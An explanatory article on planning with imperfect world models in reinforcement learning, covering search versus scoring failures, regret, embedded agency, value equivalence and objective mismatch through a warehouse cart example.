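# Limits of trial and error for planning with imperfect world models

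## World models, plans and the ways a plan can fail

In artificial intelligence, a world model is whatever an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. It may be a neural network trained on video, a set of equations, or a hand-drawn floor plan. An agent with a world model can compare plans before it acts on any of them. Where the model's predictions differ from the world, the agent can lose value, time and effort by following a plan based on them. It can reduce that loss by computing longer or by trying things out and watching the result, and each method reduces a different part of the loss.

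### Agents, rewards and models

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a loop between an agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent that it acts on. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent uses it to update its state, a summary of the situation such as "third aisle, facing north, half a metre per second". The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. An observation reveals the whole state of the environment in simple problems, but rarely in a real building.

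A reward is a number that arrives after each action, and it defines the agent's goal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) separates this immediate measure from value, which measures performance in the long run. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there if it follows that policy. Many formulations also discount, so that a later reward counts for less:

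$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delay of 100 steps shrinks a reward to about 37 percent of its face value.

Model-free agents find a policy purely by acting and observing the rewards. Other agents also use a world model, which *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines as a probability distribution $p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$: given the present state and action, it assigns probabilities to the next state, the next observation and the reward. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of their surroundings and test actions on them before acting. That paper uses the term only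 for compressed models of physical processes. A wider sense is more useful for planning, because a wrong map and a wrong neural network both produce model error, the difference between what the world model predicts and what the world does.

An agent can plan with its world model in two ways, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls decision-time planning and background planning. In decision-time planning, the agent imagines several futures when it has to act and takes the action that leads to the best one. In background planning, it trains a policy beforehand on imagined experience and then follows that policy without looking ahead. Decision-time planning adapts at once to a new goal but can require a lot of computation at every step, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, whereas a policy trained in imagination needs little computation to act but depends heavily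 on the quality of the model. Some systems combine the two. MuZero, a game-playing program, uses a learned policy to propose moves and a search through imagined futures to refine them. Model error affects both kinds of planning, because a decision-time planner relies on the model at every decision and a policy trained in imagination has already learned from the model's errors.

### How a planner looks ahead

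*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small planner with all the usual parts. An encoder turns the current camera image into a short list of numbers, the starting state, and turns an image of the goal into a target of the same form. A predictor takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The planner feeds each predicted state back into the predictor with the next action until it reaches the planning horizon, the number of steps ahead that it considers. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. Its score is the squared distance between the last predicted state and the target, $\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$, and the planner looks for the action sequence with the lowest score.

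It cannot try every sequence. With only ten possible actions, a plan of 100 moves comes in $10^{100}$ versions. Many planners therefore use the cross-entropy method, which *Bilinear World Models* (2026) credits to Rubinstein (1997) and which runs as follows:

1. Start with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over whole action sequences, with a mean and a spread.
2. Draw $N$ sequences from it, roll each one out through the world model, and score where it ends.
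3. Keep the $K$ sequences with the best scores, known as the elites.
4. Reset the mean and the spread to those of the elites, and draw again.

The method uses only the model's scores, so it works equally well on a neural network and on a hand-drawn map. Singh's reproduction of LeWorldModel in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) used 300 sequences per round, 30 elites and 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000 imagined sequences per plan. The agent may not execute any of these sequences. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) examines closely related planners in which the agent executes the mean of the last elites, a sequence the planner never scored.

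The agent can also replan before it finishes a plan. In this approach, which engineers call model predictive control, it executes only the first part of the plan, observes the resulting state, and plans again from there. Maes and colleagues adopt replanning because the planning horizon involves a trade-off. A longer rollout looks further ahead, but it takes more computation and its prediction errors accumulate.

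### A cart in a warehouse

Suppose that a cart must reach a door at the far end of a warehouse within 100 moves. The delivery is worth 100 points, minus one point for each move the cart is late, with no discounting. The cart's world model is a floor map that is correct except that it omits a wet patch in the main aisle. On the map, the main aisle takes 100 moves and a side aisle takes 112, so the planner scores the routes at 100 and 88 points and sends the cart down the main aisle. The cart's wheels spin on the wet floor, so it arrives after 130 moves and earns 70 points.

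Model error is the cause here. A cart can also arrive late, or never arrive, for other reasons, and someone standing at the door can't tell these causes apart.

Even with a dry floor and a perfect map, the cart might go by the side aisle because none of its 9,000 sampled sequences contained the turns that lead into the main one. This is a search failure, in which the planner never considers a good plan that its model would have preferred. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) detect this fault by scoring a solution already known to work with the planner's own rule. If it scores better than everything the planner tried, the search missed it, though they acknowledge that a larger search might miss it too. *IMWM* (2026) reports an experiment that removed prediction error by giving the planner the environment's true dynamics in place of a learned model. With the same limited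 search budget, the planner barely improved, and on one task it did worse. The experiment covered one budget and one scoring rule, so it leaves open what a much larger search would do, but it shows that perfect prediction alone does not guarantee a good plan.

Model error instead causes a scoring failure, in which the planner considers a good plan but rejects it because the model gives a bad plan a better score. The wet aisle on the cart's map is an example. The most direct test for model error is to replace the model with the world itself. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes such a test on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks, using the real simulator as a perfect predictor. Any failure that remains must have another source.

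Chance can spoil a plan even when the model is perfect and the search thorough. Suppose the cart's radio link drops out on one trip in fifty, and the model includes exactly this rate. On the unlucky trip the cart arrives late, but the model needs no correction. Repeated trips distinguish bad luck from model error, because the dropouts average out to what the model predicted, while crossing the wet patch takes 30 moves every time. Simulated benchmarks can exclude chance almost entirely. When Jia and colleagues replayed the known solutions to 64 of their development tasks, all 64 reached the goal again. A warehouse is not repeatable in this way, so lessons from these benchmarks need to be applied with some care.

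The remaining cause is a goal measure that misstates progress. Suppose the cart's planner scores plans by the straight-line distance between the cart's final position and the door. A dead-end bay two metres from the door, behind a wall, then scores better than a spot in the open aisle ten metres away, so the planner will steer into the bay even if its map is flawless. Singh found a similar problem in TwoRoom, a simulated pair of rooms joined by one door. The planner scored plans by the squared distance between the predicted state and the target. As the agent got farther from the goal, this score stopped rising at about 80 units and fell beyond about 120, so moving away could improve it. In 26 of 37 failed attempts on distant goals, the agent ended farther from the goal than it began.

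The case is persuasive because Singh kept the model and the search and changed only the scoring rule, using one learned from the number of steps between pairs of recorded images. Success on goals 100 steps away rose from 13 of 50 to 49 of 50. However, the evidence comes from one simple environment, with a single training run for each version of the model. On the weights that the original LeWorldModel team released, the learned rule raised success only from 7 of 50 to 17 of 50, while a cruder rule based on the agent's decoded position reached 35 of 50. Singh attributes this to the released model's predictions drifting further from real states, into a region where the learned rule is unreliable. The causes can therefore interact. A goal measure that works on accurate predictions may fail on poor ones, so a scoring failure alone does not show whether the measure or the predictions are at fault.

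### Friction and how to measure it

Friction is the loss, delay and rework caused by differences between a plan's world model and the world. The word comes from Carl von Clausewitz, who used it in *On War* for what separates real war from war on paper. Bad luck and poor search can do just as much damage, but that damage is not friction. Three quantities measure the damage from any cause, so tests like those above are then needed to identify the cause.

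**Promised minus delivered value** is $\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the plan that the agent chose, $\hat V$ is the value that the model predicts for a plan, and $V$ is the value that the plan has in the world. For the cart, it is $100 - 70 = 30$ points. Jia and colleagues report the same kind of gap on Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. In all 68 cases where the planner's top-scored sequence failed, the real cost exceeded the predicted cost, by a median factor of 2.3.

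**Regret** is the value lost compared with the best available way of acting, $V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi)$. The cart would have earned 88 points by taking the side aisle, so its regret is 18. The best possible plan is seldom known in experiments, so Zhang and Li compare with the best of 64 candidate sequences, each of which they actually execute. They rescale the result so that 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than a random pick.

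Their measure also helps to separate the causes of failure. On PointMaze, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, one model's choices had a regret of 0.61. When the same goal measure scored the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones, regret fell to 0.06, so prediction errors caused nearly all of it. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the same substitution lowered regret only from 0.58 to 0.53. Better predictions would have helped little there, because the goal measure ranked the outcomes badly.

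**Repair effort** is the work that the agent and the people around it do once the world no longer matches the prediction. The cart backs out of the puddle, a worker dries the wheels, somebody corrects the map, and the planner runs another 9,000 rollouts. The score already includes part of this effort as late moves, so adding the three figures would count some losses twice.

A plan can deliver exactly the value it promised and still have regret. Suppose now that the floor is dry, but the map still shows a pallet in the main aisle that someone removed last week. The cart takes the side aisle, arrives after 112 moves as predicted, and earns its 88 points. The gap between promised and delivered value is zero, but regret is 12. An agent that looks only for surprises will not find this error in the map, however often it makes the trip.

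The link between the two quantities is a line of algebra:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

For the wet patch, the equation becomes $18 = 0 - 12 + 30$. The outer brackets hold the model's errors, which matter when the model scores the best plan too low or the chosen plan too high. The middle bracket can be positive only if the planner passed over a plan that its own model scores higher, which is a search failure if the goal measure is sound.

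### Trials in the model and trials in the world

The cart can try an action sequence in its model or in the world. A trial in the model runs the sequence through the cart's map, as the cross-entropy method does 9,000 times before the cart moves. Such a trial uses computation and brings no new observation, so no number of them will add the wet patch to the map. A trial in the world, where the cart drives, takes moves and time and sometimes damages the cart, but its result can contradict the model.

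Replanning combines real and imagined trials, since each short stretch of driving is a real trial that corrects the starting point for the next round of imagined ones. On PointMaze, Zhang and Li had one model plan once and follow the plan to the end, and it succeeded in 111 of 144 episodes. With replanning, it succeeded in 131. New observations explain much of the improvement, though perhaps not all of it, because an agent that replans also searches again at every step and so does more computing in total. The model's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so the observations corrected the agent's estimate of where it was but didn't change its model of how the world works.

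A search failure seems to call for more trials in the model, and a puddle missing from the model seems to call for a trial in the world. It is less clear which kind of trial would help with chance or a misleading goal measure. Making one more crossing doesn't stop the radio link from dropping out on the next, and a cart that measures success by straight-line distance may drive into the same bay every day and record progress each time. Which of the four causes can each kind of trial remove, and with what drawbacks?

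## Is every model wrong in some respect?

If a worker added the wet patch to the cart's map, the map would still leave something out, perhaps a loose floor tile or a parked trolley. Many people would say this is true of any map, and would quote the British statistician George Box's slogan "all models are wrong". SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) traces those words to his 1976 paper, which conveys the idea that some models are useful but doesn't state it in those words. Box's examples were the normal distribution and the straight line. He wrote that neither exists in nature, but that a statistician who assumes them can often derive results that match the real world closely enough to use.

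People use the slogan to make three increasingly strong claims: that a model is wrong somewhere, that it is wrong about something that matters for the current goal, and that it is wrong in a way the agent cannot detect or repair. If the cart's map shows green shelves as blue, the map is wrong but the cart still arrives on time. The wet patch missing from the map does matter for the delivery, but the first crossing reveals it and somebody can then mark it. The removed pallet that the map still shows is harder to detect, though one drive down the main aisle would show that it is gone.

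### The argument by premises

The argument that every model is wrong in some respect starts from the agent's limited size. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant make it in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018), an essay on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Idealised theories of rationality place the agent outside its environment, where it can hold an exact model of everything and think through every action. An embedded agent cannot do this, because an exact model of its world would have to include the agent itself in every detail, and that self-model alone would be as big as the whole agent. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) similarly argues from physics that a real agent cannot keep a one-to-one copy of the world, because its memory, its computing speed and its channel to its surroundings are all finite.

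In reinforcement learning, this idea is called the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed. Amii (2023), the Canadian institute that hosted an early talk on it, says that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. This is an empirical guess about many problems, not all. Sutton makes a stronger claim in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company the two founded to build agents that never stop learning. He says it is obvious that the world is massively more complex than any agent, because the world contains many other agents.

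*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis mathematically. Earlier work imposed limits on the agent directly, for instance by capping its memory. This paper instead makes the agent part of its environment. The environment must be able to carry out any computation, and every small part of it must change by the same rule, which depends only on the part's immediate surroundings. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in this environment is a finite patch of the grid. Some of its cells receive observations, some send out actions, and the rest serve as memory.

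Such an agent is limited by its number of internal states. A patch with ten two-coloured memory cells has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ of them. Without new input, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it cannot reproduce a signal that repeats only every 2,000 steps. A larger patch can reproduce that signal but will fail on one with a long enough period. For every finite agent, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot realise, and the infinite grid is always large enough to contain them.

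Their main theorem concerns a quantity that they name interactivity. Let $b$ be the agent's record of observations and actions, and let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. The interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1}),$$

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that can also read the agent's past. A future of all zeros scores close to nothing, because a short program produces it anyway. A future of coin flips also scores close to nothing, because the past doesn't help. A thousand random digits followed by the same thousand again would score high, since the repeat is complex in itself but easy to produce from the record. The theorem states that an agent seeking to maximise a computable version of this quantity runs up against its finite capacity, and does worse if it ever stops learning.

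This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The computable version of interactivity compares the prediction errors of a frozen predictor with those of one that keeps learning, so an agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero, as Lewandowski and colleagues point out. The need to keep learning is therefore largely built into the measure. The theorem doesn't cover agents that don't seek interactivity, such as a cart whose only goal is to reach a door.

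Another premise is that finite data fit many models. Suppose engineers measure the cart's braking distance at five speeds and find a curve $f(x)$ that passes through all five points. Then

$$f(x) + c\,(x-x_1)(x-x_2)(x-x_3)(x-x_4)(x-x_5)$$

passes through them too, whatever the value of $c$, and the curves disagree at every other speed. A sixth measurement rules out all but one value of $c$, but a term with six factors then brings back an infinite family. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, make a related point about large simulations. A forecaster can cover uncertainty about the starting state by running the simulation from many starting points, but the possible structures of the model are uncountably many, so it is unclear why a handful of different models should bracket the truth. All this is a reason for doubt, and no more than that. The simplest curve through the five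 points may happen to be the right one.

Measurements also have finite precision. Lewandowski and colleagues give a version of this premise for embedded agents, whose sensors are made of the grid's own cells and so cannot read arbitrarily small parts of it. Such an agent may also need several ticks of the environment's clock for each step of its own. Its estimate of the present state is therefore slightly wrong. A cart that measures its position to the nearest centimetre will still get through a door a metre wide, but in a chaotic system such an error grows.

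The last premise is that the world changes, partly in response to the agent. MIRI gives the example of a mapmaker who must draw the final route of an unfinished road, knowing that the construction crew will look at the map and deliberately build a different route. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, add that a world whose laws never change can still seem to change to a small agent. Such an agent has to discard part of its past, so it fails to anticipate later observations that follow from what it discarded. Their example is Rule 110, a row of cells that all update by one fixed table with eight entries. The agent sees only part of the row, and the hidden cells keep affecting what it sees next.

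Kumar and colleagues want test environments in which the lowest achievable prediction error falls in proportion to $1/c^k$, where $c$ is the agent's capacity. With $k = 1$, ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth, and no finite capacity cuts it to zero. Their Rule 110 experiment roughly meets this benchmark specification, but nobody has measured such a curve for the real world as a whole.

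### How far the premises reach

A model smaller than the world has to leave things out, but an omission is an error only when the missing thing affects something the model predicts. A floor plan can leave out the ceiling without error because it predicts nothing about the ceiling. In physical systems, though, missing things nearly always affect some prediction at some level of precision. For example, humidity changes the wheels' grip, which changes the travel time, if only by a millisecond. So a model of a physical system is almost certainly wrong somewhere.

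None of the four premises refers to a goal, so they give little support to the claim that the model is wrong where achieving the goal requires it to be right. For example, an infinite grid can contain a lamp that blinks every second step, and an agent with a single bit of memory can predict that lamp forever. The task determines whether the agent needs to predict the lamp or the rest of the grid.

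In practice, model error is often a matter of degree. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes an earlier system by Lazic and colleagues that controlled the cooling of a data centre. The system collected data for three hours, fitted a linear model of the centre's temperatures and planned with it. The true dynamics are non-linear, so the model had the wrong form, but the system still cut cooling costs by 9 percent. Simulator-trained controllers had saved 17 to 23 percent in other buildings, and the thesis attributes part of the difference to the linear model. The buildings differ too much for a clean comparison, but the error evidently reduced the savings without eliminating them.

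There is even a theorem that points the other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent which reliably reaches long chains of goals must have learned a good deal about how its environment works. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads to a certain next state, and let $\hat P$ be the estimate that an observer could extract from the agent's choices alone. Suppose that for every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then

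$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the model's error on an event with probability 0.5 is at most 0.075. For the cart's radio link, which drops out on one trip in fifty, the permitted error is 0.021. This is larger than the dropout probability of 0.02, so an agent could treat dropouts as impossible and still meet the standard. A competent agent's model must therefore be roughly right about common events but may be badly wrong about rare ones. The proof assumes an environment that is finite, fully visible to the agent and governed by fixed probabilities. These assumptions contradict the big world hypothesis, so the proof doesn't refute it.

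The claim that errors can't be detected or repaired has the least support, and Sutton and Javed, who proposed the big world hypothesis, don't believe it. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a world model can be checked against ground truth, because you predict what will happen and then see what happens. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed contrasts a simulator written by engineers, which improves only when a human notices a fault, with a model the agent learns and can keep correcting by itself. Both men see the errors in every model as the reason to keep correcting it. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh similarly cite a theorem by Dong and colleagues (2022) that bounds how much worse a small learning agent can do in a complex world than the best agent without such limits.

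An agent with finite capacity may be able to fix any particular error in its model without being able to keep all of its errors fixed at once. When its memory is full, it must forget something to store a correction.

### Chess, software, planets and markets

Chess is a counterexample to the literal claim that every model is wrong. A short program can contain the complete rules and predict the board after any legal move without error. *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, an essay in The Gradient, notes that the list of moves in Othello provably determines the whole board, and contrasts this with the physical world, where there is no reason to think a text description determines the state. The rules of chess don't predict the opponent's choices, but a plan that wins against every legal reply doesn't need to predict them. Formal proof has no opponent to predict, since a checker accepts or rejects each step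 by fixed rules.

Even a perfect model doesn't make planning easy. Demski and Garrabrant concede in the MIRI essay that an agent smaller than its world might have exactly the right model and still work out the model's consequences only very approximately. If a chess program has the correct rules and still loses, its search failed, and the right remedy is more computation. Its model is also perfect only for the game itself, since the rules of chess don't predict a power cut during a tournament.

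Software with a complete test suite shows that an error can matter a great deal and still be quick to find. A programmer may misjudge an effect that determines whether a change achieves its goal, but a test will fail within seconds and the programmer can undo the change. A suite is complete by definition if the goal is only to pass the tests, but it is rarely complete if the goal is to give customers a program that works. A function that takes one byte has 256 possible inputs, and a suite can test them all. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests per second. Most real suites therefore test only a sample of inputs, and an error on an untested input stays hidden until a user encounters it.

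Newton's model of the planets is wrong about Mercury's orbit. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's equations predict, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers can still use the model to forecast next year's eclipses, but over tens of millions of years the orbits are chaotic, and then far smaller errors matter. Urbain Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in 1859, and astronomers spent decades looking for an unseen planet that might account for it. In 1915, Einstein resolved it by replacing the equations themselves. An agent can learn from a failed prediction that its model is wrong, but the failure may give little help with correcting it.

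The claim that every model is wrong in some respect is most plausible in a market that reacts to trades. A model fitted to past prices treats the price as given, but a large buy order pushes it up. If this effect is regular, the trader can learn it like any other pattern. Forecasting is harder when other people respond to the forecast itself. Suppose that publishing a forecast $p$ moves the price to $60 + 0.4p$. A forecast of 80 then produces a price of 92 and is wrong, while a forecast of 100 produces a price of 100 and is correct. A correct forecast can therefore exist even when the market reacts to it, as long as the resulting price equals the forecast.

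The road crew in the MIRI example leaves no such point for any definite map, but a forecast in probabilities can sometimes still succeed. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each choose every move a third of the time predict each other's odds correctly, and neither gains by switching. But this equilibrium depends on the players already knowing what they face, and MIRI treats learning it from experience as a separate and harder problem. Real traders also come and go and copy one another, so the reaction that a model learned last year may no longer hold. Here the model is wrong about the price the trader cares about, and a fix can be out of date by the time it is ready. The trader can still detect the error from losses in the account, but it takes many trades to tell them from bad luck.

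### Model-land and the ways out of it

An agent that never compares its model with anything else may not notice any of this. Thompson and Smith use the name model-land for the hypothetical world in which simulations are perfect. Quantities in model-land are easy to confuse with real ones because they often share a name, as the cart's predicted and actual travel times do. Frequencies can be confused in the same way. If the cart arrives on time in all 9,000 rollouts down the main aisle, the probability of punctual arrival is 100 percent in model-land, but the real probability depends on a puddle that none of the rollouts contains. Thompson and Smith use the term Big Surprise for such an event, which the model cannot produce and therefore gives a probability of zero.

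They describe two ways to address this problem. The more effective one is to test the model repeatedly on new outcomes and record how well it predicts them. This is possible in what they call weather-like tasks, where outcomes can be observed soon and often. One of these researchers advised a network of humanitarian organisations that needs up to 72 hours to decide on releasing funds. Past performance indicated that forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan are fairly reliable several days ahead, which gives the network enough time to decide. The weather model is certainly wrong in some respect, but it was adequate for that decision.

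In climate-like tasks the outcome comes too late to help, so forecasters have to rely on expert judgement and on how well the model reproduces the past. Thompson and Smith cite an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in which climate models gave a 90 percent range for the global temperature in 2100, but the panel's experts put the chance of the temperature falling within that range at only about two in three. This was a larger correction than refining the simulations would have produced. Such judgement is fallible, but planners cannot avoid it by taking a simulation's output at face value, because doing so means judging the model to be perfect.

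Unlike a trial in the model, a trial in the world leaves model-land. The cart's daily delivery is weather-like, so the cart will find most of the important errors in its model if it tries more than one route. A one-time expedition is climate-like, and the strongest reading of the slogan is nearly true for it, because no observation can expose the error before the decision. This problem comes from late feedback, and would also arise in a small world where feedback was late.

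### Is the slogan trivially true?

If "wrong" only means "not identical to the world", every model is wrong by definition, and a planner learns nothing from being told so. Some statisticians dislike the slogan "all models are wrong" for a different reason. Mark van der Laan called it "complete nonsense", according to *In Response to ‘Statistics as a Science, Not an Art’* (2015), a letter in Amstat News from a reader who disagreed with him. Van der Laan wanted statisticians to start from a true model rather than from convenient formulas that everyone knows are false. A statistical model is a set of possible distributions, and it is true if the set includes the real one, so a model can be made true by making the set wide enough. "The next crossing will take between 90 and 1,000 moves" is very probably true of the wet aisle, but it doesn't help a planner choose between that aisle and a detour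 of 112 moves. To choose, the planner needs a more precise prediction, which has a greater risk of being wrong.

Even the mild claim matters for proofs that an ideal learner will end up acting well, because they generally assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner started with. MIRI points out that the known optimality results for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, make this assumption. An embedded agent cannot rely on it, so these proofs do not guarantee that such an agent will act well, though it still may.

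In the passage that *All models are wrong, but some are useful* (2024) reproduces, Box argues that elaboration will never produce a correct model, so a scientist should look for what is "importantly wrong" and not worry about mice when there are tigers about. The size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. Repainting the warehouse would make every wall on a coloured map wrong without hindering the cart, but the cart loses 30 moves to a wet patch that covers only a few square metres.

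## Which model errors change the outcome

A planner uses its world model to rank plans, so a model error does no harm as long as the best plan still ranks first. Suppose the warehouse floor is dry, and the true values are 100 points for the main aisle and 88 for the side aisle. If the map's score for each route is off by less than 6 points, half the gap, the main aisle still scores above 94 and the side aisle below 94. Larger errors are also harmless when they affect every plan equally. If the map omits a slow ramp that every route crosses, all the scores are too high by the same amount. The cart arrives later than predicted, but its regret is zero because no other route would have been faster. The missing wet patch did change the outcome, because it made the score for one route wrong by 30 points and didn't affect the other.

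### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact definition of models whose differences do not matter. It rests on the Bellman update, one step of the calculation that many planners use to find the value of a policy. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the update at state $s$ is

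$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big],$$

the immediate reward plus the discounted number for the next state, averaged over the actions $A$ that the policy may take and the next states $S'$ that the model predicts. Repeating the update from any starting $v$ leads to the policy's true value if the model is correct. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if they produce the same update at every state for every policy in $\Pi$ and every function in $\mathcal{V}$. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can swap one model for the other and get the same plan.

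A single error in a map of the warehouse can lose the cart the whole delivery, while 400 errors of another kind have no effect. Suppose a miscoloured map gives all 400 wall panels the wrong colour, and a doorway map has every colour right but shows a doorway near the delivery point where there is a solid wall. Let $v$ be the number of points that the cart can still earn from each position, with no discounting and no reward before delivery. Colour affects neither where a move takes the cart nor what a position is worth, so the miscoloured map produces the correct update everywhere. On the doorway map, driving forward at the supposed doorway takes the cart to the far side, where it can still earn 100 points, so the update is 100. In the real warehouse, the cart stays where it is, and if the way round takes so long that no points remain, the correct update is 0.

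Both results depend on the sets $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$. If every policy in $\Pi$ turns aside before that wall, the doorway map is equivalent to the true one. If the cart has to fetch a box from beside the blue panels, the value of a position depends on colour, and the miscoloured map is no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies to $\Pi$ or functions to $\mathcal{V}$ can never enlarge the set of equivalent models. With all policies and all functions included, only the true model remains, or no model if the agent cannot represent the true one.

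The set can shrink quickly. In a world with 10 positions and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 360 free numbers. If the policies in $\Pi$ cover all four actions, then $k$ independent value functions leave at most $10\,(40-4k)$ of them free. Five functions leave at most 200, and ten leave none. Ten independent value functions are therefore enough here to make every transition matter, even if the agent doesn't have every conceivable goal.

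A small agent with a narrow task can exploit the value equivalence principle by using its limited memory only for what affects values. Standard training instead picks the model that best fits the observed transitions, and Grimm and colleagues prove that this model may fail to be value equivalent even when an equivalent one is available. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a later paper on the principle, notes that models trained for value equivalence can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity.

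### Accuracy as a stand-in for usefulness

Most world models are trained to predict the next state, and a planner then uses them to maximise reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named the problem that prediction accuracy can be a poor guide to reward. They used cart-pole, a benchmark in which a sliding base must keep a pole upright. Starting from a good model, they searched for small changes to the last layer of its neural network, which holds about 1 percent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's likelihood score, which measures the probability it gives to held-out observations, improved slightly. The planned actions stayed much the same except around step 25.

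Lambert and colleagues were searching for harmful errors, so this result proves that small ones exist but not that they are common. Their comparison of 1,000 cart-pole models is better evidence of how common they are. Models that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but the trend disappeared when the test data covered the whole range of states. This fits with value equivalence, since a good plan never reaches most of those states. As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave training examples more weight the closer they were to the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Models trained only on points very near that trajectory did worse, because they were unreliable as soon as the agent strayed from it.

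### An experiment that controlled where the errors fell

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, varied the location of errors separately from their size. Their agent has 60 steps on an 8-by-8 grid to pick up a key, open the only door in a wall and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter for the task: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The rest, such as a colour and the coordinates of two wandering objects, affect neither the reward nor those six.

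The experiment covered 55 models. Forty-eight of them used the grid's true rules with random noise added to each predicted step, in separate amounts for the relevant and the irrelevant numbers. The other seven were neural networks trained on recorded moves. The planner tried all 256 sequences of four moves in the model, executed the first move of the best one, and planned again.

To compare the models, they defined decision-relevant prediction error:

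$$\text{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\right].$$

Here $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the model's prediction of the $j$-th number $t$ steps ahead, $s_{t,j}$ is its true value, and $H$ is 10 steps. The weight $w_j$ is zero for every irrelevant number. With equal weights on all twelve numbers, the same formula gives the total error. Across the 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with a higher success rate. Two of the models had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152, but the one with noise only in irrelevant numbers succeeded 97 percent of the time, as often as a perfect model, and the other 37 percent.

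Even errors in relevant numbers did no harm when they were small enough. The planner rounds positions to the nearest square, so noise of a tenth of a square left success at 97 percent, but noise of a quarter of a square reduced it to 69 percent.

The experiment's design guarantees part of this result. The planner uses only the six relevant numbers, so noise in the others cannot affect its choice. The weak correlation for total error also depends on how much irrelevant noise the experimenters added. Without that noise, total error would have ranked the 48 noisy models just as well. The experiment is more informative about how large a difference can go undetected in a single accuracy figure, here 60 percentage points.

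Among the seven neural networks, however, both measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, meaning that networks with larger errors tended to succeed more often. One network, trained without counting errors in the irrelevant numbers, had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven but succeeded only 4 percent of the time, because its rollouts drifted into states unlike those in its training data. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate network only on random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. At the moment of pickup, it predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", but the door needed at least 0.5 to open. The agent never reached the goal, even though the network's average errors were small. An average over the relevant numbers can miss an error in one rare event that the whole plan depends on.

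The measure also requires knowing which numbers are relevant. In this grid, they were known from its design. When Wang and colleagues tried to identify them from a learned value function, about 40 percent of the weight went to irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure did no better than total error. Adding just the colour, which is irrelevant, to the correct list weakened the correlation among the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45.

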